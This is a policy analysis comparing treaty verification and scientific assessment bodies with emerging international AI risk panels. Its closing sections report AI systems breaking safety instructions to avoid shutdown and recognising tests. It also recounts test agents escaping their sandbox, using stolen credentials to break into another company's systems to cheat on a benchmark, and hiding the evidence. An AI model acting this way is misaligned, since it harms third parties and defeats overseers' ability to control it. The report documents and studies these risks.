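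The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel draws its members from companies, governments and universities. They serve as individual experts, not as representatives of their employers. Specialist committees cover areas such as refrigeration, foams and fire protection. Edward Parson's history of the ozone treaty, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), credits these committees with much of the treaty's success. The committee on halons, the gases in some fire extinguishers, found that people released a large share of them in tests, training and accidents, not in putting out fires. Users could therefore cut emissions quickly without giving up much protection. Fire-safety engineers would have known about these releases, which an outsider might have missed.

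The panel also judges requests for exemptions, under criteria that governments agreed in 1992. A use of a banned chemical counts as essential only if it meets both of these conditions:

- it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society
- no technically and economically feasible alternative exists that is acceptable for health and the environment

Even then, the user must have taken all economically feasible steps to reduce the amount needed, and existing or recycled stocks must be insufficient. CFC inhalers for asthma qualified for years, until manufacturers developed replacements and regulators approved them.

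A government submits the exemption request, usually because a company or industry has asked for it. The relevant committee studies the evidence, asks questions, and checks whether anyone has solved the same problem elsewhere. The panel then recommends a quantity or reports that it cannot recommend one, and the governments decide. An applicant that sends no convincing data can expect no exemption, which gives applicants a reason to share their data.

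Insiders helped partly because they could recognise a bluff. If one firm claims that no substitute works, an engineer at a competitor may already be using one. This resembles Krishna and Morgan's case of advisers with opposing biases. Members could also take what they learned back to their employers. Since the treaty had already fixed the cuts, companies could no longer save the old market by refusing to talk, and some expected to profit from the new one.

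These incentives also create conflicts of interest. A company that sells a substitute gains if the panel calls it feasible, and a company that would have to buy it may lose. The problem was especially awkward for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to sterilise soil. Developed countries were due to phase it out by 2005, but growers could ask for exemptions under a looser test, which considered whether losing the gas would cause significant market disruption. The United States asked for large amounts, partly for strawberries and tomatoes. Governments failed to settle the requests in 2003 and had to hold an extraordinary meeting the following year.

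The experts on fumigation tended to have worked either with growers and suppliers or on developing alternatives, so each side had reason to distrust some of them. In 2012 the parties adopted new rules for the panel, including a code of conduct and guidelines on disclosing interests and stepping aside from some discussions. Such rules make known conflicts easier to manage, while a ban on everyone with an interest would remove most of the people who understand the technology.

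### When governments could not agree to have a panel at all

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. A few countries might be able to change the temperature for everyone, so it seems an obvious subject for a joint international assessment.

In March 2019 Switzerland and about ten other countries asked the UN Environment Assembly to commission an assessment of solar geoengineering. The proposal also covered methods of removing carbon dioxide from the air, which some governments wanted to treat separately. The United States and Saudi Arabia, both large oil producers, led the opposition. European countries wanted the text to mention a precautionary approach, but the United States did not, and it preferred to leave the matter to the IPCC. Switzerland withdrew the proposal.

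It returned in February 2024 with a narrower request, for an expert group on solar geoengineering alone. This time African governments were prominent among the critics. Their environment ministers had called the previous year for an international agreement not to use the technology, and they feared that a new expert group would make it more respectable. Others objected to language that pointed towards a ban. The sponsors reduced the proposal to compiling existing information, but that failed too.

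Neither body would have had power over anyone. The governments disagreed mainly about what commissioning an assessment would imply, rather than about scientific facts. Those opposed to the technology saw an assessment as a first step towards using it, while others saw it as the start of restrictions.

Meanwhile, an existing body, the ozone treaty's scientific panel, devoted a chapter of its 2022 assessment to how such particles would affect the ozone layer. It needed no new mandate, because the ozone layer was already its subject. Governments that want a new technology assessed may find it easier to add a question to an established body's programme than to agree on a new body.

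### What would carry over to AI?

Several IPCC practices are not specific to climate and would suit an assessment of AI, whether or not anybody builds an "IPCC for AI". A panel could publish reviewers' comments, explain how it reached each judgement, and set up a procedure for correcting errors before it needs one.

The rules on sources would be much harder to copy. Under the IPCC procedures, authors who cite an unpublished document must send a copy to the report's support staff, and reviewers can see it on request. A developer that shared a confidential test result on those terms would be opening it to experts around the world, some from rival companies and countries.

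The IPCC has used material from outside academic journals. Peer-reviewed articles made up 84% of the references in its 2001 volume on physical science, but only 36% in its volume on limiting emissions, for which the panel also needed sources such as company reports and industry journals. So a panel can use what companies write, provided that critics can read it too.

More research papers will not necessarily help. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) notes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received over 25,000 submissions in 2025, yet there was still very little evidence about what people use AI models for. The companies that run the models have most of that information. The paper also points out that the International AI Safety Report does not insist on peer review and relies on its authors to pick good sources. That is sensible in a fast-moving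 field, but it requires readers to trust the authors more, and the glacier error came from a source that nobody had checked.

The IPCC's probability scale might not transfer well either. Climate scientists can compare many decades of measurements with models based on physics. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that there is no agreement on the best way to model the risks of AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a nuclear plant might fail, but a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings and may fail in ways that nobody listed. For AI, a term such as "very likely" would suggest more precision than the methods can deliver. An AI panel could still use the cruder labels for evidence and agreement.

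The IPCC also works slowly. It produced six full assessments in its first 37 years. Its two main rounds of review take at least 14 weeks, and governments negotiate the summary after that. The UK AI Security Institute's tests showed that AI safeguards can change greatly in six months. An AI panel that followed the full IPCC timetable would often describe models that people had stopped using. Short updates on narrow questions would help, though they would get less review.

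Climate and ozone scientists can also measure the atmosphere without a company's permission. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising again since about 2012. A study the following year used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace a large part of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Outsiders cannot detect a dangerous ability in an unreleased AI model this way.

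The ozone treaty's technology panel is probably a closer precedent for AI than the climate panel, because its experts needed information that only companies had. But copying its membership would not be enough to get the same candour from AI developers. Companies gave the ozone panel data because the treaty had already banned their product and they needed the panel's support for an exemption, whereas no international rule puts AI developers in that position.

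## How do arms-control inspectors find what a state might hide?

A state with a secret weapons programme has a strong incentive to mislead inspectors, unlike a company seeking an exemption from the ozone treaty. The IAEA faces this problem when it inspects nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) faces it when it inspects chemical plants. A smaller body in Vienna monitors the world for nuclear explosions. The treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectors.

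### Keeping accounts of plutonium

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA check. Each state declares its nuclear material and the design of the plants that hold it. Operators record what goes in and out, and inspectors compare these records with their own counts and measurements. The IAEA calls this system safeguards. IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the UN Security Council that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025, at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

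At an ordinary nuclear power station, much of the inspectors' work is counting, because the fuel comes in large metal assemblies with serial numbers. Once inspectors have counted a store of used fuel, they can leave cameras running and attach seals that would show tampering. This lets them know between visits that the contents have not changed, which they call continuity of knowledge. If a camera fails or someone breaks a seal, they may have to count everything again.

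The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which allows for losses in manufacturing, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kg of U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. If either amount of unirradiated material goes missing, the agency aims to detect the loss within a month, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Unsafeguardable Enriching Uranium and Reprocessing Spent Fuel*. These are goals, and the experts who proposed the numbers in 1977 called them provisional.

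The goal is hardest to meet at a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel. The plutonium moves through pipes and tanks as a liquid or powder, and some of it sticks to the equipment. *Nonproliferation, Safeguards, and Export Controls*, a set of course slides from MIT, gives the calculation that inspectors use:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

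Measurements have errors, so a discrepancy can appear even when nothing has gone missing. Inspectors therefore have to decide how large a discrepancy should worry them.

Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly what Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate, and measures it to within 1%. That leaves 80 kg of uncertainty, or ten significant quantities of 8 kg each. If 80 kg is one standard deviation and inspectors raise the alarm at three, which the MIT slides give as the usual threshold, the measurements would have to show 240 kg missing to trigger an alarm. Stealing 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm from about 0.13% to 0.19%.

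Closing the books every month would make a sudden loss of 8 kg easier to notice because, on the same assumptions, the uncertainty for one month would be less than 7 kg. The loss would still be far below the alarm threshold. But someone who took two-thirds of a kilogram a month would have 8 kg by the end of the year while barely changing any monthly balance. Some errors also repeat from month to month, for instance when an instrument always reads slightly low.

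The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* concludes that states should not run nuclear fuel plants unless someone can give highly credible assurances against diversion. Where accounting for nuclear material is weak, the IAEA relies more heavily on cameras, seals and frequent inspections. These make diversion riskier but do not improve the measurements.

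### What Iraq left out of its accounts

Accounting also cannot reveal material that a state never declared. Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared material and found it in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country. With help from national intelligence services, they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly with electromagnets, a method that most experts thought obsolete. At a base near Fallujah, they photographed lorries driving off with the equipment while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

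Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, the research centre that IAEA inspectors had been visiting for years. The inspectors mostly had the right to visit only agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities. According to the MIT slides, this led to a culture of not asking too many questions, though the slides call that an over-generalisation.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states can choose to adopt. A state that adopts it must also tell the agency about its nuclear research, uranium mines, and manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors may visit places outside the declared plants to settle a question, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take swabs from surfaces. A few particles of enriched uranium can reveal an enrichment plant years later.

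Without the protocol, the IAEA can at best report that no declared material has gone missing. The protocol may also allow it to report that it has found no sign of undeclared material. But inspectors still can't search at will, and they need some clue about where to look. The older method, material accounting, remains at the core of safeguards in IAEA (2014) guidance.

### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

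Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. By then the IAEA had found traces of uranium at places Iran had not declared, and it spent years asking Iran to explain them. On 12 June 2025 the agency's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors.

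The IAEA estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. If all of it were enriched to 60%, the stock would contain about 265 kg of U-235, or just over ten significant quantities. Enriching it to the roughly 90% that weapons designers prefer would take comparatively little further work.

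Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites in late 2025, but not to the bombed ones. Iran and the agency had signed an agreement in Cairo that September on how to resume inspections. Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the board passed a new resolution demanding information about the uranium. Further American and Israeli attacks from 28 February 2026 stopped inspections again. In its June 2026 report, the agency described a visit to only one site, the nuclear power station at Bushehr.

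Other sources are a poor substitute for on-site inspection. In February 2026, commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its enriched uranium. Such images can't measure what the vehicles carry. The IAEA asked to look inside the tunnels, and Iran refused. The IAEA doesn't even know the exact location of one enrichment plant that Iran has declared, because it had to cancel a planned visit when the war began.

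Iran argues that the inspections are dangerous. Its mission in Vienna said in a note that the United States sits on the IAEA's board and would inevitably learn what inspectors found (IRIB News, 2026). The mission added that nothing guaranteed this information would not guide further attacks. Iranian officials had already accused the agency of helping the attackers, an accusation Grossi "vigorously" rejected (Massoud, 2025). Iran has an obvious motive for keeping inspectors away, whatever it has done with the uranium. But its objection is not absurd, since an attacker could use an accurate record of where a state keeps its enriched uranium to choose targets.

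On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. It had put off doing so three times since finding Iran non-compliant, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). The last such report, in 2006, had led to sanctions. This time Russia and China, which can both veto Council action, voted against. They joined Iran in stating that the decision "risks politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

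The IAEA reported on 13 November that it could not determine whether Iran had diverted any declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Each month without access makes the agency's old records less useful. At a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the IAEA had lacked continuity of knowledge about the uranium for a year and a half, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, was still rejecting inspections while the agency refused to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

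### Inspecting private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, sends inspectors into commercial factories because industry needs many of the chemicals used to make weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, goes into inks and dyes, but it can also be turned into mustard gas in one step. The convention therefore sorts chemicals into lists according to how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. Plants above certain thresholds must declare what they make, and the OPCW inspects a selection of them, more than 200 in a normal year.

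Inspectors announce these visits in advance, giving five days' notice to a plant that makes the most widely used listed chemicals, such as phosgene. They check that the plant's activities match the declaration and look for signs of undeclared production of the most dangerous chemicals. The American chemical industry's trade association helped work out these rules and supported the treaty, partly because companies feared trade restrictions if the United States did not join.

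Companies also worried about their secrets, so the convention has an annex on confidentiality. Inspectors may ask only for information they need for the job. The secretariat must classify what it receives and restrict it to staff who need it, and those staff remain bound to secrecy for five years after they leave. A special commission can consider disputes between states over leaks, but the OPCW is not liable if its staff leak a secret.

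### The inspection that nobody has asked for

A state that wanted to make chemical weapons would probably not do so in a plant it had declared. The convention therefore allows challenge inspections, in which any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

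Inspectors should reach the edge of the site within 36 hours of arriving in the country and get inside within 108 hours. They can watch the exits in the meantime. In four and a half days, a state could hide documents or wash out a vessel, but it would find it harder to remove a production line.

The inspected state can protect unrelated secrets through managed access, which means negotiating how much inspectors see. The convention mentions several ways of doing this:

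- taking sensitive papers out of offices
- covering displays and equipment
- logging off computers
- testing samples only for the presence or absence of relevant chemicals
- letting inspectors choose a random selection of rooms to enter
- allowing only certain inspectors into the most sensitive areas

A state that restricts access in this way must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it is hiding has nothing to do with chemical weapons. If it covers a machine, for example, it might let inspectors measure the machine's outline or examine the pipes leading into it.

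No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years. A government that requested one might have to reveal what its spies knew, and could expect the accused state to retaliate with a request of its own. If the inspectors found nothing, the government would look foolish, and the report would help to clear a state that might have hidden the evidence well. Governments have preferred less confrontational procedures. After somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, for example, Britain asked the OPCW to identify the chemical. The OPCW confirmed Britain's analysis but did not say where the poison came from.

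The threat of an inspection may still deter some cheating. But states are so reluctant to request one that the threat may not deter a determined violator much, and nobody knows how effective managed access would be in a real challenge inspection.

### Naming the user in Syria

The OPCW, which had been cautious about assigning blame, came under pressure to do so in Syria. In August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. UN inspectors confirmed that someone had used sarin, but they had no mandate to say who. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention weeks later and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

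Chemical attacks in Syria continued, often with chlorine, which is easy to obtain. In 2014 the OPCW set up a fact-finding mission that could establish whether an attack had involved chemical weapons, but not who was responsible. Every confirmed attack led to the same argument in the Security Council, with Western governments blaming the Syrian government and Russia blaming its opponents.

In 2015 the Security Council, including Russia, created a joint UN and OPCW team to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The team blamed government forces for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two. Russia rejected the findings against the Syrian government, its ally, and vetoed the team's renewal in late 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to have its own secretariat identify the attackers. Its investigators have since blamed the Syrian air force for several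 attacks, including one that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018.

The inspectors asked whether there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone was responsible, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. They analysed samples and munition fragments, and compared witnesses' accounts with flight records. Syria refused them access to the sites, so they often depended on material others had collected.

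The new task damaged the OPCW politically. Members had usually decided by consensus, but now voted on one dispute after another, including the budget. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. Russia accused the secretariat of working for the West. Russia's supporters also emphasised leaked documents in which OPCW staff disagreed with the fact-finding mission's conclusions about Douma. The OPCW's leadership replied that the dissenters had not seen all the evidence, but the affair gave sceptical governments a reason to doubt later findings too.

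As long as the OPCW could say only that someone had used chlorine, and not who, a government could accept all its findings and still protect the culprit. After President Assad fell in December 2024, the new Syrian authorities let inspectors in, and the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the chemical programme. Assad's government had declared only about a quarter as many. Inspectors had rightly complained for years about gaps in that declaration, but they could not find the missing sites while the government was hiding them.

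### A monitoring network that leaves the verdict to others

The organisation that monitors nuclear tests avoids accusing anyone. Its treaty, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, is not yet in force because it still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. A preparatory body in Vienna operates the monitoring system anyway.

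The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, most of which are already working. Some stations detect shaking in the ground, sound waves in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air, while others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Host countries usually operate the stations, but the data goes to Vienna, where analysts work out where and when events happened and screen out those that look like earthquakes. Member states receive the analysts' bulletins and can also have the raw data. Under the treaty, the states themselves decide what an event was. This division of labour built on two decades of joint work by seismologists from rival countries.

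North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, shows why monitors combine methods. Seismic stations located an explosion, but seismic waves alone cannot distinguish a small nuclear explosion from a large conventional one. Radioactive xenon can indicate nuclear fission, and about two weeks later a station at Yellowknife in Canada detected some that could have come from the test site. After North Korea's 2013 test, stations took 55 days to detect xenon, and some tests leak too little to detect.

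A government that distrusts the analysts in Vienna can ask its own scientists to analyse the same data. A large explosion would be difficult to cover up, because stations in many countries would record it. These two safeguards are a good answer to the fear that someone might gain control of the body, at least for governments that have seismologists. Governments without them can receive every recording but still have to rely on someone else to interpret it.

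Very small explosions are harder to detect. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to its testing moratorium in a way consistent with the American "zero-yield" standard, which forbids any explosive chain reaction, however small. The Vienna organisation replied that its system was working normally and had detected nothing unusual. Both could have been right, because the system can miss a very small explosion. An on-site inspection might help settle such a question, but the organisation cannot carry one out until the treaty takes effect.

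### Why biological weapons have no inspectorate

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no means of checking compliance. The Soviet Union, one of its main sponsors, went on to build an enormous secret weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Members began negotiating a protocol on verification in 1995. By 2001 their chairman had produced a draft of about 200 pages that would have created an organisation to receive declarations, visit laboratories and factories, and investigate suspected violations.

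The United States rejected the protocol that July. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the protocol would endanger national security and confidential business information without giving much confidence that members were complying. The other governments did not go ahead without the United States, and when Washington proposed in December to end the negotiators' mandate, the convention's review conference adjourned for a year.

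Commercial secrecy was a stronger argument against inspections for biological weapons than it had been for chemical weapons. A drug company may own a microbe that took years to develop, and a swab from its equipment could contain enough living cells to copy it. Inspections could also expose gaps in biodefence, since an enemy that learned which germs a country is testing its vaccines against could work out which ones it is not prepared for.

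Inspectors looking for biological weapons would also struggle to know what to look for. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also make a weapon, and a few cells can grow into a large culture within days. There is no biological equivalent of the 8 kg threshold for plutonium, so even with perfect instruments an inspector could not detect a weapons program by checking whether material is missing.

Supporters of the protocol thought this standard was too high. Declarations and visits would have made it riskier to cheat at a large, well-equipped site, even though they would not have proved that a state was innocent. Several governments ran trial visits in the 1990s and generally reported that managed access could protect a company's secrets, but opponents replied that it could protect a weapons programme just as well.

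In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon had secretly built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available parts to find out whether terrorists could do the same. The factory made only harmless bacteria, and the US government considered the project legal defensive research. Another government that discovered it by spying might have concluded otherwise, which is an argument for declaring such work. The project also showed that a germ factory might contain little equipment for inspectors to find.

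Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds the comparison between AI and nuclear material appealing because training a frontier model takes huge, visible and expensive hardware from very few suppliers. That is a good reason to think inspectors could track training. After training, though, the model weights are at least as easy to copy as a bacterial culture.

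The Biological Weapons Convention still has only a small support unit and an annual exchange of information that many members do not join. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The United States denied it, members held a special meeting but could not agree on a conclusion, and the Security Council voted down Russia's request for an investigation. No standing body could examine the charge, so governments mostly believed whichever side they had trusted before.

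Later that year, members set up a working group to consider how to strengthen the convention, including through verification. In December 2024 the group failed to agree even on a package that would have created a scientific advisory body and a scheme for technical cooperation. President Donald Trump told the UN in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention using an AI verification system, but he did not explain how it would work. The working group has until the next review conference, due by 2027, to finish.

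### Who starts an inspection, who holds the data, who decides

The four treaties divide these powers differently.

| Treaty | Who may start an inspection | Who holds the data | Who pronounces on compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | The IAEA | The IAEA, in confidence, with reports to its board | The Board of Governors, which can report a state to the Security Council |
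| Chemical weapons | The OPCW for routine visits; any member for a challenge | The OPCW, under the confidentiality annex | The Executive Council and the conference of all members |
| Nuclear tests | Any member, if 30 of 51 council members agree, once the treaty is in force | All members | Each state judges the data; the council would review an inspection |
| Biological weapons | Nobody, although the UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged use | Each state | Nobody routinely; members can complain to the Security Council |

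Whether an inspection takes place can depend on how the voting rules treat abstentions. Opponents of a chemical challenge inspection need 31 votes out of 41 to stop it, while supporters of an inspection under the nuclear test-ban treaty need 30 out of 51 to begin one. In a dispute between two powerful states, many governments would probably prefer to abstain, which would let a chemical inspection go ahead but block a nuclear one.

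Governments also keep the final judgement under all these treaties, even when technical staff have established the facts. IAEA inspectors can report that they have lost track of Iran's uranium, but they cannot make Russia and China treat this as a reason for sanctions. The OPCW went furthest by letting its staff identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, but its members still decided how to respond.

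The test-ban organisation can be open with its data because a seismic recording reveals little besides the explosion. An inspector in a factory may see a valuable process, and an inspector in an enrichment plant may learn what an enemy would want to bomb. The IAEA and the OPCW therefore keep much of what they learn confidential, so governments that doubt their findings cannot simply repeat the analysis.

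## Which international bodies assess AI risks now, and how have they fared?

International assessors of AI risk have to rely on published research, what developers disclose, and what they can learn by testing models themselves. No international body can enter an AI company and demand its records, the way IAEA inspectors can at a declared nuclear plant. The International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel both summarise research. A network of government institutes runs joint tests, so far mostly to work out how such tests should be done.

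### The report that came out of Bletchley Park

In November 2023 Britain hosted a summit of governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration there on the risks of frontier AI. The governments also agreed to support a report on the state of the science. Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, to chair it. A British government institute provides the secretariat.

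Bengio has final responsibility for the text of the International AI Safety Report. A writing team drafts it, outside specialists review it, and an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations comments on it. Governments can object to a passage, but Bengio can keep it, whereas in Berlin in 2014 one or two governments could get material cut from the IPCC's summary. Without a veto, however, governments can more easily ignore wording they never agreed to.

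This arrangement also makes the chair's reputation important. Bengio has warned for years that AI could cause a catastrophe, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Readers who know this may give less weight to alarming passages, much as the listener in Crawford and Sobel's model corrects for an adviser's bias. They have more reason to trust reassuring passages, such as the 2026 edition's statement that early studies found AI gave novices little or no help with biology.

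Where experts disagree, the International AI Safety Report describes the competing views. The 2025 edition reported that some experts thought it implausible that humans would lose control of AI, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This is honest, but a minister reading it cannot tell whether the groups are similar in size or whether one consists of a few dissenters.

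| Date | Publication | Summit it preceded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Interim report | Seoul |
| January 2025 | First full edition | Paris |
| October and November 2025 | Two short "key updates" | None |
| February 2026 | Second full edition | New Delhi |

The short updates respond to a problem with the first full edition, which started to go out of date before it was published. The text was finished in early December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, which did much better than its predecessors on difficult tests of reasoning and programming. Bengio added a note warning that the risks might be developing faster than the text suggested. The October 2025 update covered new abilities, and the November one covered safeguards.

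The United States backed the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one. Bengio told *Time* magazine that American officials had commented on drafts and then declined to support the final version. It is unclear whether they objected to the content. The previous month the United States had announced that it would leave dozens of international organisations, including the IPCC, so it may not have wanted to endorse another international document.

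The refusal did not change the report, because the authors did not need any government's approval to publish. But most of the leading developers are American, so the US government is best placed to act on the findings.

Each edition of the International AI Safety Report is timed for a summit, but this has not guaranteed it attention. At the Paris summit in February 2025, many governments wanted to talk about investment, and US Vice President JD Vance told the audience that he had not come to discuss AI safety.

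### What the UN panel may and may not do

The UN panel has a broader membership and subject. The UN General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025, and the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives it 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report, and they can add thematic briefs. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

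The panel's task is to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The resolution allows it to set up working groups and consult outside experts informally, but gives it no power to demand data from a company, test a model or visit a site. It is therefore an assessment panel in this report's terms, and governments cannot rely on it to check whether developers keep their promises.

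The resolution also excludes military AI. This line is hard to draw, since the same model could help both an amateur and an army laboratory work on the same virus. The panel can discuss the amateur's use of the model, but if it avoids everything that bears on the laboratory's, it will have to leave out some of the evidence on how dangerous the model is.

Governments have more influence over who sits on the panel than over what it writes. The General Assembly appoints the members from a list that the Secretary-General recommends, after an open call that drew more than 2,600 candidates. The co-chairs brief the Assembly and hear governments' views up to twice a year. Unlike at the IPCC, government delegates do not approve a summary line by line.

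The panel's future is less secure than the three-year terms suggest. The Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024, called for the panel. The General Assembly will review the compact at the session that begins in September 2027 and can then decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference. By then the panel should have published only one full annual report.

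### A first report in under five months

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) took up their posts on 12 February 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. The report covers jobs, education, human rights, culture and child safety as well as the dangers of advanced models. The panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. The panel calls the institutions that could provide independent assessments "embryonic".

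Much of the panel's discussion of risk concerns AI agents, systems that plan and use tools to pursue a goal. According to one study it cites, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The panel finds no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that some already violate them. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising tests, which could make the results misleading.

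The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they wait for good evidence about a new ability, they may act too late, but if they act early, they may regulate the wrong thing. Synthesis alone cannot do much about this problem.

The report represents a "broad consensus" and, according to its disclaimer, no member has to endorse every point. Forty people from different disciplines could hardly be expected to agree on everything, especially in under five months. But the panel is also supposed to document scientific disagreement, and readers cannot learn from a general disclaimer which findings the members disputed. At the February meeting that appointed the members, Britain's representative urged them to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion, which would help more than the disclaimer does.

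Some of the launch publicity claimed too much. In its press release, the United Nations (2026) called the document the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI, although the International AI Safety Report had already appeared in two full editions. The UN could reasonably reply that the panel's members come from every region and that the General Assembly appointed them. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, also said the findings were "independently verified", which is harder to defend. The panel reviewed other people's research, including figures that originally came from companies, and had no authority to verify those figures at the source.

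Bengio's position in both bodies has a similar effect. He already knew the evidence, which probably helped the UN panel publish quickly. But if the two reports reach the same conclusion about loss of control, for example, a government should not treat this as two fully independent confirmations, because the reports share a chair and draw on much of the same research.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promises on its *Preliminary Report* page to publish its next annual report in time for the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly created the panel together with the Dialogue, a yearly meeting of governments. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, within a week of the preliminary report's release.

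### The brief on the attack by OpenAI's agents

The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, the day before the General Assembly's annual debate among national leaders. The brief covered a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed model that OpenAI had not yet released. During a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, the agents reached the internet and used stolen or compromised credentials to get into Hugging Face, where they looked for answers to the test.

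In the passages Common Dreams quotes, the panel distinguishes two ways an AI system can fail. It may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands the request, and a more capable system will make fewer such mistakes. It may also consistently pursue a goal that conflicts with what the user wants, which researchers call misalignment. Making a misaligned system more capable can worsen the problem, because it will pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

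The panel places the Hugging Face attack in the second category. In its account, the agents worked together to cheat on the test, escaped from their restricted environment to do so, and went to great lengths to hide the evidence. Several layers of protection failed, including network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and the response. The panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. It notes that although people eventually stopped this attack, they may not be able to reliably stop another.

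This is close to the work of an incident investigator, but the panel had none of an investigator's powers. It could not require OpenAI or Hugging Face to hand over logs, so it depended on what the companies, and outside investigators with some access, were willing to make public. That limit matters more for the claim about goals than for the basic facts, which OpenAI had itself disclosed and had little reason to invent. An agent that breaks into a computer may be pursuing a stable aim of its own or following a crude strategy that training happened to reward, and telling which requires detailed records of what it did before and after.

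The conditions of the test are also open to debate. Hindustan Times observes that the missing guardrails were partly a matter of design, which raises questions about the people who set up the test and how long they took to intervene. Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". He also argued that the incident was not isolated and raised serious questions about current training methods. Both points can be right, because poor security does not explain why the agents used their freedom to attack another company, but does make the incident a poor guide to how often such things would happen under normal conditions.

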